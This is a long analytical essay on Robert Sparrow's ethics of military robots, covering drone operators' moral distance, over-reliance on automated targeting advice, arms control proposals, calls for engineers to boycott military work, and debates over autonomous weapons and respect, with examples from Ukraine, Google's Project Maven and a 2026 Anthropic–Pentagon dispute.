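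One veteran's account complicates Sparrow's advice about realistic expectations. The veteran, who guided assault groups, said that their lives depended entirely on the drone operator. He had often told them that he could not see a person who sat still among the trees, and he still felt responsible for what his equipment might miss. Accurate beliefs may prevent some false regret, but they don't make this sort of responsibility easy to bear.

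The interviews cannot show how common these reactions are. The veterans were also defending their own country, often from positions the enemy could shell. An American operator who kills people in a distant country from a safe base may feel quite differently.

### Does distance make war crimes easier?

The second danger is that operators will feel too little. Sparrow argues that drones bring operators visually close to people while keeping them physically and socially remote. Predator crews could watch people in Afghanistan go about their day, even stepping outside to relieve themselves, without those people knowing they were being watched. When Sparrow watched Predator footage on YouTube, he found it strangely intimate, yet the explosions looked as unreal as those in films. He worried that operators would come to see the people on their screens as distant annoyances and kill them too readily.

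Someone had suggested to Sparrow that distance might instead reduce war crimes, because operators who are in no danger should feel less of the fear and anger that contribute to them. Arkin makes a similar argument for machines. Sparrow replies that operators still seem to feel anger at a distance. Some had told reporters that they felt powerful anger when they saw or heard American troops under fire, and a rush of adrenaline when a Predator destroyed a target. He thinks they are less likely to feel compassion and respect, which depend on some human contact with the people concerned. As drones spread, fewer of the people fighting a war will ever have met anyone who lives where it is happening.

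In this reply, Sparrow supports his claim about anger with a few press quotations, but his claim about the loss of compassion is mostly conjecture. He calls the overall effect an open question.

The Ukrainian interviews give him some support. Several veterans said that the war felt entirely real through a screen, and one said this was partly because operators shared a radio channel with the infantry and heard screams and news of the dead. But hearing their own side suffer did not necessarily make them feel anything for the enemy, and some operators coped by dehumanizing Russian soldiers. One recalled a period when he would not drink his morning coffee until he had killed someone. Another veteran, who used the same kind of screen, found every strike painful because he thought of Ukrainian troops whenever he saw a dead Russian.

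### Can a camera give the enemy a face?

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, takes the second of these responses seriously. *Drones, information technology, and distance* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) starts from the familiar view that distance makes killing easier, because attackers are less restrained when a person appears only as a dot or a piece of data, without a face. But drone crews spend most of their time watching, sometimes following one person for days or months. They see him with his children and begin to imagine his life. Coeckelbergh calls this *empathic bridging* and thinks it can lead crews to see a target as a human being again.

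Sparrow's best evidence comes from a CIA drone operator who compared the work with his earlier career dropping bombs from a plane. In the plane, he had no idea whom he had hit. With a drone, he could see men playing with their children, and after the strike he saw the bodies and the women in mourning. So whether a drone increases moral distance depends on what it replaces. It probably brings an operator closer to the victims than a bomber would, but leaves him further away than an infantryman. Sparrow's argument is strongest where drones replace soldiers on the ground.

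Coeckelbergh concedes that empathic bridging does not seem to stop operators from killing. This matters less than it might appear to, because Sparrow wants operators to refrain from *wrongful* killing, not all killing. Someone who carries out lawful strikes with regret, but refuses when a child walks into view, is doing what Sparrow hopes for. Coeckelbergh's evidence comes from press interviews, so it cannot show how often that happens. Empathic bridging also takes time, and an operator who finds a target and strikes it within minutes has little chance to learn anything about the person's life.

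The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that soldiers develop moral skill by experiencing war, so operators who stay away from it may never acquire that skill. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disagrees, citing Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Thompson's family valued integrity and rejected the racism around them in Georgia, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd thinks someone with this background could also judge well from a distance, and that the greater danger is how technology changes what military institutions can do.

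Thompson's example supports Sparrow on another point, however. Thompson could intervene at My Lai because he could land his helicopter. An equally decent person watching through a surveillance drone would have been one of the helpless witnesses Sparrow describes.

Interviews with Ukrainian veterans show how much institutions matter. Many told Skorokhod and colleagues that operators did not usually decide alone whether to strike when civilians were nearby. In one case, the Ukrainians held their fire when Russian soldiers occupied a building with civilians sheltering in the basement, both because of a rule from their commanders and because they did not want to hurt the civilians. In other cases, strikes went ahead despite civilians nearby, which one veteran justified by the brigade's duty to protect its infantry. A more compassionate operator might not have changed these decisions, because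 other people were making them.

### Moral buffers and automated advice

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, uses the term *moral buffer* for a feature of a system that lets operators feel detached from what they do with it. Distance is one example, and automation can be another. According to Sparrow, Cummings warns that operators may rely too much on automated parts of a weapon and make worse decisions as a result. They may also tell themselves that "the machine" made the decision.

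A weapon's design can make its operator feel detached from the killing or trust the machine too much, and these are separate problems. One operator may check a recommendation carefully, approve it correctly and still feel that the killing had nothing to do with him. Another may feel very responsible but approve a bad recommendation because the machine is usually right. Better evidence on the screen could help the second operator without helping the first. Sparrow wants designers to address both problems, so that the people responsible for an attack also feel responsible and know what they are responsible for.

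Over-reliance can cancel out the benefits of a better machine. Suppose a system recommends targets and a person approves each one:

wrong attacks = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that the operator misses

In an invented example, a mediocre system makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. Its operator is suspicious and misses only 30 percent of the errors, so there are three wrong attacks. A better system makes only five errors in 100 recommendations, but its operator has learned to trust it and misses 80 percent of its errors, so there are four wrong attacks. The better system reduces wrong attacks only if its operator misses fewer than 60 percent of its errors. Designers who measure only the software's accuracy could easily overlook this.

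The operator also needs independent information about targets, because a camera image that misled the software may well mislead the operator. Time pressure makes the problem worse, because an operator with a few seconds for each recommendation can do little more than accept it.

One of the Ukrainian veterans described how this can feel. He had once fought with only binoculars and a machine gun, and was amazed by DELTA, the Ukrainian system that combines information from drones, satellites and other sources on a digital map. It gave him so much information, he said, that he could "just take it and do it". He meant this as praise, and he was glad that nobody had to take risks to get the information. But an operator who feels that nothing more is expected of him is less likely to notice when the map is wrong, although the veteran's remark does not show that DELTA led him into any mistakes.

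### Sparrow's remedies

Sparrow admits that designers cannot stop an operator determined to commit a war crime, or decide in advance whether each attack is justified, but they can make careful decisions easier and careless ones harder.

Sparrow's main proposal is better sensors and interfaces. Before an attack, these should draw on reports from human sources as well as images to help the operator understand who a target is, what he has done and what he intends. Afterwards, they should show the operator what the attack did to people. Sparrow thinks operators can learn to decide well only if they have a vivid sense of what is at stake.

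He also wants operators to have alternatives to killing. A ground robot in a city should let its operator speak to the people around it, including civilians, and might carry less-lethal weapons. An operator who can tell a man to put down his rifle may learn more from his response than from watching more video.

Because the operator is not in danger, Sparrow thinks there is room for extra checks before an attack. In a footnote he adds that when an enemy shoots at a drone, its operator cannot justify firing back as defense of his own life. But friendly troops may still be in danger, so the system must sometimes allow a quick response. This exception could be very large. One Ukrainian veteran gave the need to protect infantry as the reason for strikes near civilians.

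Another option is to station operators in the country where their drones fly, so that they meet local people and learn something about the culture. Sparrow thinks this might also reduce their stress.

Finally, Sparrow criticizes controls modeled on the PlayStation and Game Boy. Armies chose these controls because recruits already knew how to use them, but he cites reports that operators tended to confuse their work with a game. A trainer of Predator pilots said that crews needed reminding that they were killing people. The Ukrainian veterans mostly rejected the comparison with games, although a few used it to protect themselves emotionally. Operators quoted by Coeckelbergh rejected it too. The shape of the controller may therefore matter less than Sparrow feared. Replacing it could even do harm if operators made more mistakes with unfamiliar controls.

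Sparrow proposed these remedies without testing them, and the Ukrainian interviews do not test them either. The interviews suggest that contact with nearby soldiers can keep a war real for operators, but that is different from contact with the people the drones might kill. A proper test would randomly assign crews to different interfaces in simulated missions, some of which should end without an attack. Researchers would count both wrongful attacks and justified attacks that crews failed to make, since an interface that made crews hesitate over every attack could get friendly troops killed. They would also need to track the crews' mental health.

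### Two conflicts

Both restraint and distress need to be measured because, as Sparrow himself points out, sensors that make a battle feel more real may restrain operators but also expose them to more trauma. One Ukrainian veteran said that a feeling of unreality had helped him cope, and an interface built on Sparrow's principles would try to remove that feeling.

If vivid sensors prevent wrongful killings, it seems fair to ask operators to bear the distress, provided that the armed forces look after them. Soldiers have long risked their own lives to spare civilians. But if the sensors distress operators without changing what they do, there is little reason to use them. Designers can somewhat reduce the conflict between preventing wrongful killings and protecting operators by focusing on information from before an attack, when it can still save the person on the screen. Footage of the aftermath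 can only influence later decisions. Even so, an operator who has come to know a target well may suffer more when the attack is justified and goes ahead.

The other conflict is about distance, which protects operators from the enemy but detaches them from the people they may kill. Moving them closer would put them at risk, as the shelling of Ukrainian drone positions shows. Sparrow thinks the right choice depends on the system, its role and the intensity of the war. He adds that operators confined to a base near the front would face this danger without learning any more about the local people than they would at home.

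## Should engineers build these weapons at all?

Sparrow's advice on sensors, controls and communication links is for people who have already agreed to build weapons. In a footnote, he raises the question of whether they should have agreed. He writes that, in a world of widespread poverty and looming environmental catastrophe, the labor and resources devoted to the military are "frankly, morally obscene". He adds that non-military spending might do more for national security or a just peace, and that professional associations face the question of whether to speak out against their members' military work. He doesn't pursue the subject further because it arises for all military technology, not only robots.

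That reason is weak by the paper's own standards, since Sparrow discusses several other problems that aren't specific to robots. But he took up the larger question elsewhere, starting within months of this paper.

### Limits on the weapons

In *Predators or Plowshares?*, Sparrow (2009) argued for an arms control agreement on robot weapons. He accepted that the weapons were useful and might make some parts of war more ethical. But he worried that if every country pursued these advantages, all could end up worse off than if none had.

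Sparrow did not think that killing at a distance justified a treaty, since countries already accept shelling from battleships and bombing from B-52s. In the 2010 interview he called the objection to distance "rather weak" and suggested that drone operators might be more reluctant to kill than artillery gunners, because they see the results. This is in tension with the WarBot paper's concern about moral distance, although a problem can deserve a designer's attention without justifying a treaty.

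His main reason was the risk of war. Robots could make it politically easier to start a war on purpose, and they could also start one by accident. Drone operators work in shifts, so an armed drone can patrol just outside a rival's airspace almost continuously. The rival would have very little time to work out whether an attack had begun and would be under pressure to mobilize. It might also send its own drones to shadow the patrol, which would create more chances for a collision or a misunderstanding. If the drones were autonomous, one could start a war by firing without a human decision.

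Sparrow wanted countries to begin by limiting the range of unmanned systems and the length of their missions. If they could not agree on that, they should ban armed systems from operating near other countries' territory in peacetime. At a minimum, they should cap the destructive power that long-range systems carry. He also wanted some way to resist the development of autonomous weapons, which he thought would be more controversial.

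Sparrow acknowledged that a ban on weapons research could easily cover half the work in a computer science department, because research on robot soccer or search and rescue has obvious military uses. Inspectors would also struggle to verify what a robot can do, because drones with the same engines, sensors and weapons may behave very differently if their software differs. Engineers could develop better software in simulation and install it later. Sparrow took these difficulties as a reason to act early. The difficulty of verifying software also suggests that limits on range, payload and deployment would be easier to enforce than limits on autonomy, since inspectors can examine an airframe and track where it flies.

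The United States had little reason to negotiate while it was so far ahead. Sparrow expected this to change over two or three decades as China, Russia and others caught up. In the interview, he proposed starting with bilateral or regional agreements. According to ICRC's *Rob Sparrow*, he also helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro.

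### The case for a boycott

Treaties depend on governments, but Sparrow (2012) appealed directly to engineers in *"Just Say No" to Drones*. He compared military funding to a drug, saying it is always available, tempting to try, hard to give up, and more attractive when other jobs are scarce. He also thought relying on such funding was bad for people's "moral and psychological health". This is a factual claim, and the comparison with drugs is not evidence for it.

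According to Lab Online's *Call to boycott killer robots* (2012), Sparrow argued that military robots make it easier for governments to start wars, and that the ethics of building them depends partly on what governments use them for. He considered the invasions and occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan immoral. By that reasoning, an engineer who improved the Predator was helping to fight unjust wars, however carefully she designed it.

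Whether engineers should build these weapons therefore depends on the war. Sparrow contrasted killing people overseas in unjust wars with defending a homeland against invaders, so his argument gives a Ukrainian engineer in 2026 little reason to refuse work on drones and a Russian engineer a strong reason. The answer is less clear for most engineers, who may spend years on a system without knowing where their government will use it or which other governments will buy it. They have to judge the wars a country is likely to fight rather than a particular war.

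Sparrow recognized that refusing military work could seriously harm a person's career. A student looking for a doctoral place in robotics might have to choose between a military project and leaving the field. He therefore addressed the robotics community as a whole and hoped it would discuss how to support those who refused.

Another reason for engineers to refuse together is that isolated refusals will usually do little to stop a weapon. Suppose a project needs ten engineers and forty qualified people would take the job. The first thirty refusals change only who gets hired, and the thirty-first leaves the project short. In practice, even a few refusals may raise costs or cause delays, and an engineer may refuse alone simply because she doesn't want to take part in wrongdoing.

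Boycotting military funding is also an imperfect way to avoid helping the military. The rule is easy to follow because engineers generally know who pays them, but a student who writes robot soccer software on a civilian grant may end up helping the military more than one who studies batteries on a military grant.

### A duty to use drones

The philosopher Bradley Strawser reached a very different conclusion in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argued that commanders must not expose their soldiers to potentially lethal risks unless doing so achieves some good that they can't achieve more safely. So if a remotely operated drone can do a job in a just war as well as a manned aircraft, and is as good at sparing civilians, it would be wrong to send a pilot, though using a drone doesn't make an unjust mission just.

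Sparrow agrees with much of this. In the interview he extended his view of bomb disposal to weapons like the Predator, whose use would "often be ethically mandated" if the alternative was to endanger a person doing the same task. The disagreement is over what this means for engineers. Strawser's principle concerns which available weapon a commander should use, but Sparrow's distinction between using a weapon and developing it still applies, because a weapon that saves soldiers in each war may also lead to more wars.

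Suppose a war fought with manned aircraft kills 100 of a country's soldiers and 1,000 civilians, and drones cut the soldiers' deaths to 20 without changing the civilians'. Total deaths fall from 1,100 to 1,020, so drones increase deaths overall if they make wars more than about 8 percent more frequent. If they also cut civilian deaths by a quarter, the total falls to 770, and wars would have to become about 43 percent more frequent to cancel the benefit. Nobody has reliable figures for how drones affect the number of deaths per war or the frequency of wars. The example also leaves out enemy soldiers and treats every additional war as a loss, though some might stop a massacre that governments would otherwise have ignored.

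In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) summarizes the legal scholar Paul Kahn's objection to such interventions, which is that a government that fights without risk to its own troops values their lives highly while leaving the people it claims to be rescuing in more danger. This objection is serious if the robots increase the danger to civilians, but it is weaker where the realistic alternative is no intervention.

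Kahn also thinks that removing all risk undermines the usual justification for killing enemy soldiers, which is that they are a threat. If enemy soldiers can't harm anyone on the attacking side, the attackers should act more like police, who may kill in far fewer circumstances. In 2010 Sparrow regarded "riskless warfare" as the most important ethical issue about robot weapons, but he doubted that the threat soldiers pose could fully explain when it is permissible to kill them. Soldiers may attack sleeping enemies, who threaten nobody until they wake up. Kahn's argument also applies only where the enemy is harmless, and a drone crew in Nevada may be safe while the infantry it supports is under fire.

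### Does better design make the weapons respectable?

Anyone who accepts the case for a boycott may object to the WarBot paper itself. Telling engineers how to build weapons ethically could reassure them that the work is acceptable and give armies a way to present their weapons as humane. Sparrow would probably reply that armies already use these machines, so people will die unnecessarily if designers ignore the problems he describes.

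The reply is convincing where the advice changes how a weapon works without making anyone more likely to build or use it. But Sparrow notes that some of his ethical goals coincide with military ones. Better sensors help an operator spare civilians and find more targets, so an army would pay for them even if it cared nothing about ethics. It has less reason to pay for less-lethal weapons or for a display that shows operators the effects of an attack. It may therefore adopt only the militarily useful advice while claiming to follow all of it.

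The objection is therefore strongest against weapons that armies have not yet deployed, because a promise of ethical design may help win approval for them. It applies more to Arkin's plan to program the rules of war into robots than to Sparrow's advice about the Predator. It has almost no force against bomb disposal robots, because they are worth having.

Sparrow's revisions to the paper suggest that he saw the tension. Springer reissued it in the *Handbook of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* in 2015 and again in 2023. In the 2015 text, Sparrow moved the remarks about military work from the footnote into the introduction, where engineers were more likely to read them. He now addressed people who had "chosen to work as the designers" of these systems. He also gave a new reason for not discussing whether they should have made that choice, namely that he had already argued the point at length in the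 2012 article. He cited Strawser in support of using robots for dangerous jobs, so readers could follow up both sides.

### Would a perfect robot still be wrong?

"Building a Better WarBot" treats unlawful killing by autonomous weapons as a problem that better technology might reduce. In 2016 Sparrow asked whether something would still be wrong with a weapon that always identified its targets correctly. If so, better design could not fix the problem, and engineers would have a reason to refuse the work whichever war their country was fighting.

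As in his other later work, Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might identify targets reliably in limited settings, and he adds that they might do it better than people. But he denies that outperforming human soldiers is enough to justify using them. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow thinks an army that uses a machine knowing it will break the rules can defend this only if the number of deaths is all that matters.

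He also rejects an appeal to civilians' consent. People in a war zone may prefer robots to badly trained nineteen-year-olds with rifles, but if an invader gives them only those choices, their preference does not amount to consent.

The main argument comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons. A soldier who decides that someone is a legitimate target has at least considered whether that person has a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon picks the target, nobody has considered whether the person it kills has that right.

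Sparrow acknowledges a problem with this version, which treats the robot as the killer. A robot without moral agency may be only a tool of the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away doesn't know whom it will kill either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If those weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon is not.

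He therefore relies on a second version, in which respect partly depends on shared social understandings. For example, mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation varies between societies. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He interprets this hostility as a widespread belief that killing people by robot treats them "like vermin", and concludes that this belief justifies trying to ban the weapons.

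Jenkins and Purves replied in an article with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argue there is no real difference here between autonomous weapons and weapons that armies already accept. They also suggest that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, but would kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons, sending the weapons is consistent with respect. Sparrow answered in a short rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016).

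The first objection seriously weakens the Nagel version, as Sparrow had half admitted. It does less damage to the version based on convention, because societies can treat similar acts differently without being confused. The second objection shows that respect for civilians may conflict with respect for enemy soldiers. If a ban would lead to many civilian deaths, shared revulsion seems too weak a reason to keep it. Conventions can also change, so people who have watched robots defend their towns for years may no longer find them degrading. On the version based on convention, part of the wrong would then disappear. Hostility in a survey may also reflect a fear that the machines will make mistakes, which is a different objection.

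### Treaty talks and refusals

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Sparrow's committee, ICRAC, made statements to the 2015 meeting, including one on the challenges that growing autonomy poses for the law of armed conflict. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the governments asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

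In November 2025, a large majority in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution supporting this work, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Sparrow had expected the United States to become more interested in limits as its rivals acquired similar weapons. By the 2025 vote, drones had spread much further than in 2009, but this had not made the United States more interested in limits.

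Engineers have had some success in changing what their employers do. In 2018 Google decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to improve intelligence and targeting. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* describes a choice between keeping skilled employees who objected to military work and keeping contracts potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The episode is close to what Sparrow hoped for, because the employees acted together and were hard to replace. But the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

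A dispute in February 2026 concerned particular uses of AI rather than military work in general. The AI company Anthropic, which already supplied the Pentagon, refused to let it use the company's models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable. The Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement kept people responsible for the use of force.

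Anthropic's position on weapons is closer to that of "Building a Better WarBot" than to that of the 2012 boycott. Anthropic objected to one military use because the technology was not yet good enough, but it accepted other military work. That objection weakens as the technology improves, whereas an engineer who thinks her country's wars are unjust has more reason to worry about a weapon that works well.

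### Who read the paper?

The WarBot paper has had a modest influence on scholarship. By mid-2026, Crossref, a registry of academic publications, had counted 61 citations of it, while *Killer Robots* had hundreds. Crossref counts citations of the handbook versions separately, so 61 is somewhat too low, but the paper would still have fewer citations than *Killer Robots* if they were included.

*Killer Robots* gave philosophers and lawyers a single bold claim, the responsibility gap, to attack or defend. It also became a standard reference for opponents of the weapons. *A case for "killer robots"*, which argues that military AI may be good for peace in the long run, found 4,450 articles on killer robots and AI in Google Scholar and described them as almost unanimously calling for an end to the weapons' development. It lists *Killer Robots* first among its examples. The WarBot paper instead offers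 practical trade-offs, which are harder to campaign on or respond to.

Citations are also a poor measure of whether the paper reached the people Sparrow wrote it for. The handbook presented his advice to drone engineers, but an engineer who used one of his ideas in a control screen would have had no reason to cite him.
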